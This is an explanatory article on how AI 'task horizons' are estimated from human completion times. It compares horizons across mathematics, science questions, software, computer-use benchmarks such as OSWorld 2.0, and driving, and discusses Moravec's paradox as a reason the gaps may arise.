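# Why AI task horizons are far longer in mathematics and text-based work than in computer use and driving

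## What is a task horizon, and how is it estimated in different fields?

A task horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a person with the relevant skill needs for it. The usual measure is the 50% horizon, though an 80% horizon is also used. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, introduced the measure in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used it to compare models from six years on one scale. Human working time provides a common unit that ordinary test scores lack, since 60% on a mathematics exam cannot be directly compared with 60% on a programming test. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the comparison to other fields and estimated that horizons for mathematics, science questions and programming were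 tens of times as long as those for operating a computer through its screen.

A competent bookkeeper for a small shop takes a minute to enter one receipt, an hour to reconcile a month of receipts with the bank statement, and several days to prepare the yearly accounts. If an AI system gets nearly all of the one-minute jobs right, half of the one-hour jobs and almost none of the longest ones, its 50% horizon is one hour. That hour is the bookkeeper's working time, so the horizon would be the same whether the system finished the reconciliation in four minutes or ran all night. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents (models equipped with software that lets them use tools and act in steps) are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

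A system's 50% success rate at a given task length reflects both differences between tasks and chance variation between attempts at the same task. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same clustering when they reanalysed METR's public data on 26 AI systems. When a system attempted the same task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent at the fitted success rates.

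A task here is a unit of work that cannot be split into independent pieces. METR considers a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems to be a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task.

### The logistic model

To get from scores to a horizon METR borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. There, a candidate's chance of answering a question depends on the gap between the candidate's ability and the question's difficulty. METR puts the logarithm of human completion time in the place of difficulty. For its comparison across fields it used this form:

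p = c + (1 − c) · σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability that a system completes a task, t is the time a human takes to complete it, and h is the system's 50% horizon in the same unit. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings from the task's length to the horizon. It is 3 if the horizon is eight times as long as the task and −1 if it is half as long. The slope β sets how strongly each doubling affects p. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 1/2. The chance of getting the task right by guessing is c.

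If we ignore guessing (c = 0), a task exactly as long as the horizon has a 50% chance of success, whatever the slope β. Each doubling of the task length t divides the odds of success (successes per failure) by e^β. On METR's own software tasks, β averaged roughly 0.6, so the odds shrink by a factor of 1.8 per doubling. Success therefore falls from 50% at the horizon to 35% on tasks twice as long and 23% on tasks four times as long. An 80% success rate requires odds of four to one, so at this slope the task must be about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which agrees with the roughly fivefold difference Kwa and colleagues measured. If the slope were zero, human time would not predict success and the horizon would have no meaning.

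The guessing term, c, matters for exams. METR set it to zero for free-response questions and to 1/n for multiple-choice questions with n options. For the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it used 1/1000. On questions with four options, a system at its horizon solves half and correctly guesses a quarter of the rest, so it scores 62.5%. Kwa and colleagues had fitted a simpler formula without c.

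The model assumes that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount each time the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for a curve instead of a straight line, and on METR's software tasks they found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere.

### Three routes from scores to a horizon

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, so they had results for every agent-task pair. For the July 2025 study, METR instead used scores that others had published on nine existing benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Its method for estimating a horizon depended on how finely those scores were broken down.

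With scores for single tasks, or at least for groups of easy, medium and hard ones, METR estimated h and β together by maximum likelihood. This means searching for the pair of values under which the observed successes and failures would have been most probable. Some invented scores show how it works. Suppose an agent attempts nine tasks at each of three lengths:

| Human completion time | Tasks completed | Odds of success |
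|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 8 of 9 | 8 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 6 of 9 | 2 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 3 of 9 | 1 to 2 |

Each row is two doublings longer than the one above it, and the odds of success fall to a quarter each time. Each doubling of task length therefore halves the odds, so e to the power β is 2 and β is about 0.69. The odds are 2 to 1 at 16 minutes, so they are even at 32 minutes, which is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is 8 minutes, where the odds are 4 to 1. No task in the set takes 32 minutes, so the 50% horizon comes from the curve. Real scores scatter around the curve, and the horizon may be longer or shorter than any task in the set. METR warned that many of its estimates were extrapolations of this kind.

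The fitted slope, β, also helps test whether a task horizon is a meaningful measure for a benchmark. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models had a β below 0.25, which means that doubling the time a task takes humans changed the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28.

Many leaderboards publish only an overall percentage, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. In such cases METR set β to 0.6, the slope of its own software tasks, and searched for the value of h at which the predicted average over all the task lengths equalled the published score. The invented agent completed 17 of its 27 tasks, or 63%, which gives a horizon of about 34 minutes by this shortcut and 32 by the full method. The two estimates are close because the horizon lies well inside the range of task lengths. METR cautioned that errors can be large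 when the horizon is far from the middle of that range. On METR's own suite, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method and always within a factor of two.

Driving needs a third method because a journey has no natural set of tasks to pass or fail. METR counted an hour of driving without a disengagement (the human driver taking over from the system) as success at a one-hour task. If a disengagement is equally likely in every minute and the average time between disengagements is k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k). This chance falls to one half when t = k ln 2, or about 0.69k, so a system that averages 60 minutes between disengagements has a 50% horizon of about 42 minutes. The horizon is shorter than the average because a few very long stretches without a disengagement pull the average up. METR had distances reported by Tesla drivers and converted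 them to times by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways.

### Where the human times come from

Every benchmark needs a human time t for each task, and the quality of that number varies more than any other part of the method. METR's own suite has the best record of these times. It combines 97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours from HCAST, seven eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, and 66 single steps of software work that take a person seconds. One of the shortest tasks is to pick out which of four files is a shell script, and one of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks while being timed. For HCAST and RE-Bench they made 558 attempts, of which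 286 succeeded, and the human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. The professionals had no background knowledge of the projects, so their times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the code.

Even here, some of the human times are estimates. Kwa and colleagues used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that lacked human times. METR (2026) later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate instead of measured times. METR's fit treats all of these times as exact, as ErnestScribbler (2026) pointed out on the forum LessWrong in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the newest version of the measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities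 are improving rapidly*. It adds tasks with far longer estimated times, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. While the set was being made, experts reported how long each question took. METR later averaged the two expert figures for each question in GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset.

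Nobody had timed a group of people on the mathematics questions, so METR estimated human times from exam rules and one researcher's experience. The AIME gives 180 minutes for 15 questions. Thomas Kwa, who had sat it four times, assumed that the longest question should get five times as long as the shortest, which gives roughly 5 minutes for the first question and 24 for the last. To account for failed attempts, METR used the expected total time until somebody succeeds as the human time. If only one person in ten solves a question, this is about ten times the length of one attempt. Kwa put a strong contestant, one who scores about 10 out of 15, at a 98% chance of solving the first question and 10% for the last. On these assumptions, the last question counts as a task of about four hours, longer than the whole exam. Basing the estimates on a better contestant would have shortened the human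 times, and therefore the horizons.

MATH is a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Kwa timed himself on problems from it, without a calculator, until he had enough examples at each level. He got 24 of 28 right and adjusted the times for his errors. LiveCodeBench consists mostly of programming puzzles from the practice and contest sites LeetCode and AtCoder. For its human times, Kwa used figures he recalled from preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one, with a spread from half to double each figure. METR had limited confidence in these figures. The slope on LiveCodeBench was much steeper than on METR's own suite. For the two slopes to match, hard problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones, rather than five times as long, as in Kwa's figures.

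The human times for computer use come from recordings of people doing the tasks. OSWorld tests whether an agent can carry out everyday jobs in ordinary desktop programs, usually from screenshots and with mouse and keyboard actions. METR took the lengths of the human demonstrations in the OSWorld paper and multiplied them all by 1.38, because people had succeeded at only 72% of the tasks. WebArena tests agents on working copies of websites such as shops and forums, where they can read the page structure as text, and its human times come from published traces of people doing the tasks. METR lacked task-level results for AI agents on both benchmarks, and listed them among the data it most wanted. Without them, it could not check how strongly the human times predict failure in computer use, which has the shortest horizons in the comparison. Contest mathematics, which has the longest, has a different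 weakness, because its human times are largely one person's judgement.

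## How large are the differences, and do they still hold in 2026?

In July 2025, METR estimated that the best models had 50% horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in mathematics, science questions and software, and horizons 40 to 100 times shorter in computer use. METR had measured a horizon of about 100 minutes on its own software suite, so the horizon for computer use was between 1 and 2.5 minutes.

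| Field | Benchmarks | Best 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME, MATH | 50 to 200+ minutes | about 3 months on AIME |
| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | 50 to 200+ minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Software | METR's suite, LiveCodeBench | 50 to 200+ minutes (about 100 on METR's suite) | 2 to 6 months (about 4 on METR's suite) |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter, or about 1 to 2.5 minutes | similar to the fields above |
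| Driving | Tesla's Full Self-Driving | close to the main group in METR's first draft | about 20 months |

Computer-use horizons were far shorter than those in the other fields but doubled about as often, and METR put the lag at about two years. This is consistent with the size of the gap, since a 40- to 100-fold difference is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which take 21 to 27 months at four months each.

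METR considered the result for any single benchmark fairly noisy and was especially unsure about OSWorld. It had almost no other short-horizon fields to compare, so it could not say whether such fields would catch up or stagnate.

In METR's first draft of the comparison, the time horizon of Tesla's driving system was close to those for mathematics, science questions and software, and only computer use was far below. Driving stood out because its horizon grew slowly. The 2025 comparison is therefore good evidence of a large gap for computer use, but showing a shortfall in driving requires other evidence.

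### Software

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the growth in METR's software estimates from 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR first estimated 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5; the 3-hour figure comes from its enlarged task suite.

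The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had too few failures on long tasks to estimate the upper end precisely. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from Anthropic, and warned that its suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took the new 50% horizon to be 16 hours and objected to the alarm it caused. He argued that success half the time is a low bar and that the graph covers only software development. The same model's 80% horizon is much shorter; the writer Ramez Naam gives it as 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. For a comparison between fields, though, the choice of success level matters less than Marcus suggests. If success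 falls with task length at the same rate in both fields, the ratio between their horizons is the same at 80% as at 50%.

Kinniment and colleagues published the newest version of the measurement in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, it shows that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. On the original plot, the horizon doubled every four months.

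According to Naam, Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated the horizon of the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours, or about a working week. Todd extrapolated this figure from an index of general capability that Anthropic computes for its own models, not from observed success rates on tasks of that length, so it is much less secure than the earlier values.

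### Mathematics and science questions

Contest mathematics no longer yields a usable horizon, because the best models get nearly every question right. The logistic model needs failures as well as successes to place the 50% point, and when failures are rare, one careless mistake can change the estimate more than months of progress. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of the 15 AIME questions takes a person 12 minutes, the exam's average. With β at 0.6, a model with 13 correct answers has a horizon of about 1 hour and 45 minutes. With 14 correct, the horizon is over 4 hours, and with all 15 it is infinite.

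METR already had this problem with GPQA Diamond in 2025. Weaker models did worse on questions that took experts longer, but the best models did almost as well on long questions as on short ones. METR left out individual results in which the success rate fell too little as questions got longer.

Time horizons are difficult to measure on mathematics problems that no person has solved. In late November 2026 the blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that allows a computer to check every step. A blog's report is weak evidence for such a large claim, but even a universally accepted proof would not give a horizon. The task has no human completion time, because no person had finished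 it before, and one success does not give a success rate over comparable problems. The horizon in mathematics is probably very long, but nobody can currently estimate it reliably.

### OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld has also become so easy that it no longer separates the best systems. Its median task takes a person about two minutes, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, and its collaborators therefore built a test of much longer tasks, described in *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026).

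The new benchmark has 108 tasks. Agents work in ordinary desktop programs and on 31 websites that the researchers host, including sites for e-mail, banking and team chat. Annotators estimate that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours of active work, 48 times as long as in the original benchmark, and that about 70% of the tasks take more than an hour. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim by reading the company's guidelines, finding the right amounts in receipts and bank records, and entering them in an outdated web portal.

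The scoring programs compare the final state of the computer with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. A partial score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent meets. Binary completion counts a task only if the agent meets every checkpoint. The chart in Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* shows binary completion, which is the right measure to compare with METR's software horizons because those also depend on finished tasks.

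In the first OSWorld 2.0 results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. By late November, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard in *OSWorld 2.0* by Snorkel AI, a research and data partner of the project. It completed 44.33% of the tasks and had a partial score of 77.67%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 completed 39.25%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.34%.

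It is safer to treat the leading score, 44.33%, as the best result so far than as Claude Opus 5's typical performance. A second entry for the model, with the same maximum effort and the same way of batching actions, scored only 31.43%. With 108 tasks, a score in this range has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the 13-point difference. Newer models may do better. Snorkel AI has no OSWorld 2.0 entry for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, though both are near the top of several of its other leaderboards.

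Agents have 500 steps for each task, a limit that seems to have lowered the early scores very little. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action per step, completed 4.6% of tasks within 150 steps, 13% within 300 and 13.9% within 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13% under each limit. Whether the limit lowers scores matters for the comparison with software, because METR gave models enough computing power on its own tasks for their performance to level off.

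### Converting the scores into horizons

Rearranging METR's logistic formula gives a rough horizon for each of these scores. Ignoring guessing, and treating every task as if it had the median length t, the horizon h is

log₂ h = log₂ t + ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

where p is the share of tasks completed and ln is the natural logarithm. For Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, t is 96 minutes and p is 0.206. The odds of success are then about 0.26 to 1, and their logarithm is −1.35. Dividing by METR's default slope of 0.6 gives −2.25, so the horizon is two and a quarter doublings shorter than 96 minutes, or about 20 minutes.

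| System | Benchmark and median length | Score | Rough 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | original OSWorld, 2 minutes | 83.5% | 13 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0, 96 minutes | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OSWorld 2.0, 96 minutes | 27.34% | 31 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | OSWorld 2.0, 96 minutes | 39.25% | 58 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld 2.0, 96 minutes | 44.33% | 74 minutes |

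This is cruder than METR's own shortcut, which uses the full spread of task lengths. Using the lower entry for Claude Opus 5 would give 39 minutes.

The two results for Claude Opus 4.8 differ only by a factor of about 1.5, even though one extrapolates upwards from tasks of two minutes and the other downwards from tasks of an hour and a half. METR noted that two benchmarks in the same field also allow a rough estimate of β if their tasks are similar enough. Between the original OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, the median task length rises by 5.6 doublings and the log-odds of success fall by 2.97. That implies a β of about 0.53, close to the assumed 0.6, and a horizon of about 17 minutes. The tasks in OSWorld 2.0 are also more complex, so some of the fall in success may have causes other than length.

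Converting the overall scores in *OSWORLD 2.0* gives horizons of 11 minutes for GPT-5.5 and 17 minutes for the best run of Claude Opus 4.7. Success rates by task length suggest somewhat shorter horizons. The two models complete only 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. If all those tasks took the full 45 minutes, a slope of 0.6 would put the horizons at 9 to 12 minutes. Many of the tasks are shorter, so the true values are probably lower.

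The same breakdown suggests that a single slope may not fit all task lengths. No model succeeds on more than 10% of tasks lasting 137 to 163 minutes, and no model in the breakdown completes a longer one. A model with a horizon of 17 minutes and a slope of 0.6 should still succeed on about 12% of tasks lasting 163 minutes. The conversion may therefore overstate Claude Opus 5's horizon too, but checking this would require its results by task length.

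### Software and computer use compared

Software and computer-use horizons both grew roughly tenfold between early 2025 and the middle of 2026. Computer-use horizons rose from about 2 minutes in March 2025 to 17–20 minutes in June 2026, doubling every four and a half to five months. Software horizons rose from about 100 minutes to about 16 hours in almost the same time, so they remained roughly 50 times as long as computer-use horizons.

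| Date | Software | Computer use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | about 100 minutes | about 2 minutes | about 50 |
| May and June 2026 | about 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | about 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.8) | about 48 |
| November 2026 | 30 to 40 hours (Todd's estimate) | about 74 minutes (Claude Opus 5) | 24 to 33 |

The ratios for 2026 compare different models, which could exaggerate the gap. Comparing Claude Opus 4.6 in software with Claude Opus 4.8 in computer use gives a more cautious figure, because the earlier model is unlikely to be much better at software than the later one. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in software is about 36 times Opus 4.8's 20-minute horizon in computer use. The confidence interval on the 12 hours is wide, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 15 to nearly 200.

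The smaller ratio in November may not mean that computer use is catching up. With Claude Opus 5's lower leaderboard entry, the ratio would be 46 to 62. But Claude Opus 5 already had a successor by then, so its score may understate what the best models could do in computer use. At four months per doubling, ratios between 24 and 48 correspond to a lag of about 18 to 22 months, slightly less than the two years METR estimated in 2025.

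Errors in the human times are unlikely to remove a difference this large. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as big as the typical spread between people would lengthen or shorten METR's software horizons by a factor of 2.3. If the software horizon were shortened by that much, the smallest ratio in the table would still be about 10. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

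Records of real work pose a more serious challenge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded in October on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. A line through the two results reaches 50% at a little over two hours, far below Todd's 30 to 40. For 80% success, Naam estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Specialists may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed, but Naam finds the difference too large for this to explain fully.

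Claude Opus 5's 74 minutes in computer use does not look short next to OpenAI's two hours. XLANG Lab modelled its tasks on real office work, with the necessary information scattered across files, messages and old records. These tasks may resemble OpenAI's internal work more than they resemble METR's self-contained software tasks, and that difference may explain part of the measured gap. The original OSWorld's tasks are short and self-contained, yet Claude Opus 4.8's 83.5% on them converts to only about 13 minutes, which suggests that a large gap would remain even between self-contained tasks.

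## How much of the difference comes from measuring difficulty in human time?

Measuring difficulty in human time can distort a comparison between fields in two ways. First, the estimates may be wrong because someone assumed a bad slope, timed an unsuitable person or left broken tasks in the test. Better data would fix those errors. Second, even with perfect data, a minute of human work may be much harder for a machine in one field than in another. Simple arithmetic can bound most of the estimation errors, but the second distortion could in principle be any size.

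### The assumed slope

For computer use, METR assumed the same slope (β = 0.6) as for its own software tasks. The choice of slope affects the horizon most when a score is far from 50%. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of the original OSWorld's tasks, which take people about two minutes each, so its odds of success were about 5 to 1. Its horizon is the task length at which those odds would fall to even. With a slope of 0.6, that takes 2.7 doublings of task length, which gives a horizon of 13 minutes. A slope of 1.2 would halve the number of doublings and give 5 minutes, while a slope of 0.3 would double it and give 85 minutes.

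The same calculation for other scores gives these horizons, in minutes:

| Score and median task length | β = 0.3 | β = 0.6 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, original OSWorld: 83.5% at 2 minutes | 85 | 13 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, OSWorld 2.0: 20.6% at 96 minutes | 4 | 20 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5, OSWorld 2.0: 44.33% at 96 minutes | 57 | 74 | 84 |
| Best system in spring 2025, original OSWorld: 42.5% at 112 seconds | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

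With only the original OSWorld, the comparison depends heavily on the choice of slope. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in software is about 12 hours, which is 55 times as long as a computer-use horizon of 13 minutes but only 8 times as long as one of 85 minutes. OSWorld 2.0 rules out most of this range because its tasks are longer than the horizon, so a gentle slope shortens the estimate instead of lengthening it. At a slope of 0.3, the original OSWorld would give Claude Opus 4.8 a horizon of 85 minutes, while OSWorld 2.0 would give it 4 minutes. The two benchmarks agree at a slope of about 0.53, with a horizon of 17 minutes.

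If OSWorld 2.0 tasks are also harder than original OSWorld tasks that take people the same amount of time, the true slope is gentler than 0.53, and the horizon for tasks like the original ones is longer than 17 minutes.

The gap in spring 2025 hardly depends on the slope. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noted at the time that the best system on OSWorld scored 42.5% and that people took a median of about 112 seconds per task. That score is so close to 50% that the horizon stays between 0.9 and 1.6 minutes for every slope in the table. Claude Opus 5's score of 44.33% on the *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard is also close enough to 50% that the slope makes little difference to its horizon.

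Software estimates have wide margins of error too. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that the error bars had usually been a factor of about two in each direction. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with error bars from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa said he did not know whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

### Human failures and the choice of person

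METR divided every human time by 0.7236, people's success rate on the original OSWorld, to allow for their failures. This correction lengthens the computer-use horizon and narrows the gap.

METR made no such correction for its own software tasks, although only about half of the human attempts at the longer ones succeeded. It argued that many people failed for reasons that do not apply to AI systems. Epoch AI mentions missing expertise, boredom and a pay scheme that encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early.

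Treating software and computer use alike would widen the gap. Dividing the software times by their success rate would roughly double them and lengthen the software horizons. Dropping the correction on OSWorld would shorten the computer-use horizon by 28%. METR acknowledged that the unequal treatment may make its software horizons too short compared with those in other fields.

The people used for comparison also differ from field to field. METR measured software against contractors, science questions against experts in the subject, and contest mathematics against a strong school contestant. These people may not be equally good at their tasks.

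In mathematics, it matters a lot whose time is measured, because the human times include failed attempts. METR's contestant needs 24 minutes per attempt at the last AIME question and rarely solves it, so the question counts as four hours. A contestant who was just as fast but succeeded 90% of the time would bring that down to 27 minutes, nine times shorter. The first question would stay at about five minutes. Even if the whole mathematics horizon shrank ninefold, from 100 minutes to 11, it would still be several times the 1 to 2.5 minutes METR estimated for computer use in 2025.

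Kwa pointed out that top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would also be faster than METR's contractors. But an experienced office worker who knows every menu and keyboard shortcut would be faster than the people who recorded OSWorld's demonstrations. Measuring AI systems against the best people would therefore shorten horizons in both text-based work and computer use.

Other conventions have smaller effects. Averaging people's times with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would have made METR's human times about 25% longer. For OSWorld 2.0, two annotators each estimated a range for every task, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. A task that both annotators put at 10 to 30 minutes therefore counts as 20 minutes, even if it really takes 12. This method is crude, but its errors would change the horizon much only if they were in the same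 direction on most tasks.

### Broken tasks and easy scoring

Epoch AI's *OSWorld* examines the original benchmark's tasks, which come from forums and tutorials. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. Most tasks take fewer than ten steps. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the 361 tasks, including wrong answer keys, scoring programs that were too strict or too lax, and instructions too ambiguous to follow.

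Such errors matter most for systems with high scores. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, Claude Opus 4.8's 83.5% would be 93% of the valid ones, and its horizon at a slope of 0.6 would rise from 13 to 38 minutes. This is an upper limit, because overly lax scoring inflates scores. The best score of spring 2025 would have risen only from 42.5% to 47%, which would have lengthened the horizon by about a quarter.

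The audit also found a bias in the opposite direction. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the agent types text commands, and another 30% can rely heavily on Python scripts. Agents can therefore earn part of their computer-use score by programming. If Claude Opus 4.8 solved all of these tasks, it solved 70% of the rest, which would give a horizon of about 5 minutes for work that requires the screen.

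Epoch AI found less serious ambiguity in several other tasks. Real requests are often ambiguous too, but a better score on ambiguous tasks may mean that a model has become better at guessing what the test's authors wanted. The benchmark also changes over time. A major update altered most of its tasks, the maintainers later revised 10% of the instructions, and another 10% of the tasks depend on live data from the web. Some of the apparent growth in computer-use horizons since 2025 could come from these changes.

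Benchmark tasks are also not typical of real work. METR expects all benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, because researchers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and score, and AI developers can easily train models on such tasks. According to Kwa, benchmark creators also tend to pick tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within a year or two.

This selection probably lengthens horizons in every field, including computer use, since programs also score OSWorld tasks. Correcting for it would shrink the gap only if it lengthens software horizons more than the others. That is quite possible, because OpenAI's agents fall far short of the benchmark horizons on the company's own research tasks. Nobody has published a similar record for real office work, so the size of the effect on the ratio is unknown.

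### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known argument that human effort is a poor guide to how hard a task is for machines. He observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast is now known as Moravec's paradox.

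Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to see, move and handle objects for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has built large, efficient parts of the brain for it. Abstract thought is much newer, less than 100,000 years old by Moravec's guess. People are therefore fast at seeing and moving, and so unaware of the work involved that these skills seem simple. They are slow at formal reasoning because their brains have had little time to adapt to it, even though it may need little computation.

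If he was right, human time partly measures how well evolution prepared people for a task. A person can spot the "save" button in a crowded window in a second because people have a highly developed visual system, while checking a page of algebra may take ten minutes. For a machine without that visual system, finding the button may be harder than checking the algebra.

A simple formula shows what this does to horizons. Let d be the machine difficulty in one minute of human work, so that a task of t minutes has difficulty d × t. Let A be the AI system's ability, defined as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon is the length at which d × t equals A:

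h = A / d

Suppose a system has an ability of 1,000 in arbitrary units. If each human minute of programming contains 10 units of difficulty, its programming horizon is 100 minutes. If each human minute of computer use contains 1,000 units, its computer-use horizon is 1 minute. The horizons differ a hundredfold although the system's ability is the same.

Success rates alone cannot separate ability (A) from difficulty per minute (d). In the logistic model, log₂ h becomes log₂ A − log₂ d, so halving the ability has the same effect on scores as doubling the difficulty per minute. A short horizon in computer use may mean that AI systems are bad at it, that people are unusually fast at it, or both.

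Arithmetic is the extreme case. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by the school method takes a million single-digit multiplications. At one per second, a person would need about 278 hours, or seven working weeks, not counting the additions. A calculator program does it almost instantly and without error, so its horizon in arithmetic has no practical limit. Yet the same program cannot tell a cat from a dog, which a person can do in less than a second. Its arithmetic horizon is long largely because people calculate slowly, so it is almost no evidence of the program's general ability.

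In a less extreme example, described by Epoch AI, Tamay Besiroglu calculated that chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days. He had to assume a speculative relation between chess ratings and human thinking time, so the exact figures are unreliable. Large language models can similarly find details in texts that would take a person days to read. By contrast, Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

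The formula also implies that if the same ability improves in every field and the difficulty per human minute stays fixed, all horizons should double equally often and the ratios between them should stay constant. The ratio between the software and computer-use horizons fits this well, since it was about 50 in both March 2025 and mid-2026. But this is weak support, because the ratio would also stay constant if developers had started serious training in one field two years later than in the other and then made equally fast progress.

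The horizon for driving doubled about every 20 months, compared with about every 4 for software. A fixed difference in difficulty per minute cannot explain this gap, because it would not affect how fast the horizon grows. Difficulty could rise faster than driving time, but to stretch the doubling time from 4 months to 20, doubling the length of a drive would have to make it 32 times as difficult. That is implausible, because the second hour of a drive is mostly like the first. Driving systems are also separate from the models that write software, so their ability may have grown more slowly.

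### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for agents

XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* directly compared how hard tasks are for people and for agents. It rated a task easy for people if a skilled user would need less than 30 minutes, medium if up to 2 hours, and hard if longer. It rated a task easy for agents if five models' average partial score was above 0.7, and hard if below 0.3.

| For people | Easy for agents | Hard for agents |
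|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 30 minutes) | 11.1% | 44.4% |
| Medium (30 minutes to 2 hours) | not given | 57.4% |
| Hard (over 2 hours) | not given | 76.3% |

Human time has some predictive value here, since the share of tasks that are hard for agents rises with each step. But nearly half of the tasks that people find easy are also hard for agents. XLANG Lab attributes this mostly to demands that people barely notice, such as closing a pop-up that moves around the screen or checking by eye whether an edited image looks right. It concludes that horizon trends from software carry over only partly to computer use. Moravec's argument predicts this mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for agents.

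The figure of 11.1% is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a group of only nine tasks, of which one was easy for agents, four were medium and four were hard. Few tasks of any length could reach the average score of 0.7 needed to count as easy, because the average includes weak models such as MiniMax M3, which has a partial score of 22% on the whole benchmark. XLANG Lab also describes its thresholds as illustrative. The 44.4% of tasks that were hard for agents is more informative, though it too is based on only about four tasks.

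XLANG Lab broke down binary completion by task length for all 108 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% of tasks under 45 minutes, 19% of those between 45 and 90 minutes, and 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes. GPT-5.5 completed 24%, 19% and 17%, respectively. Success rates collapsed only on tasks longer than 137 minutes.

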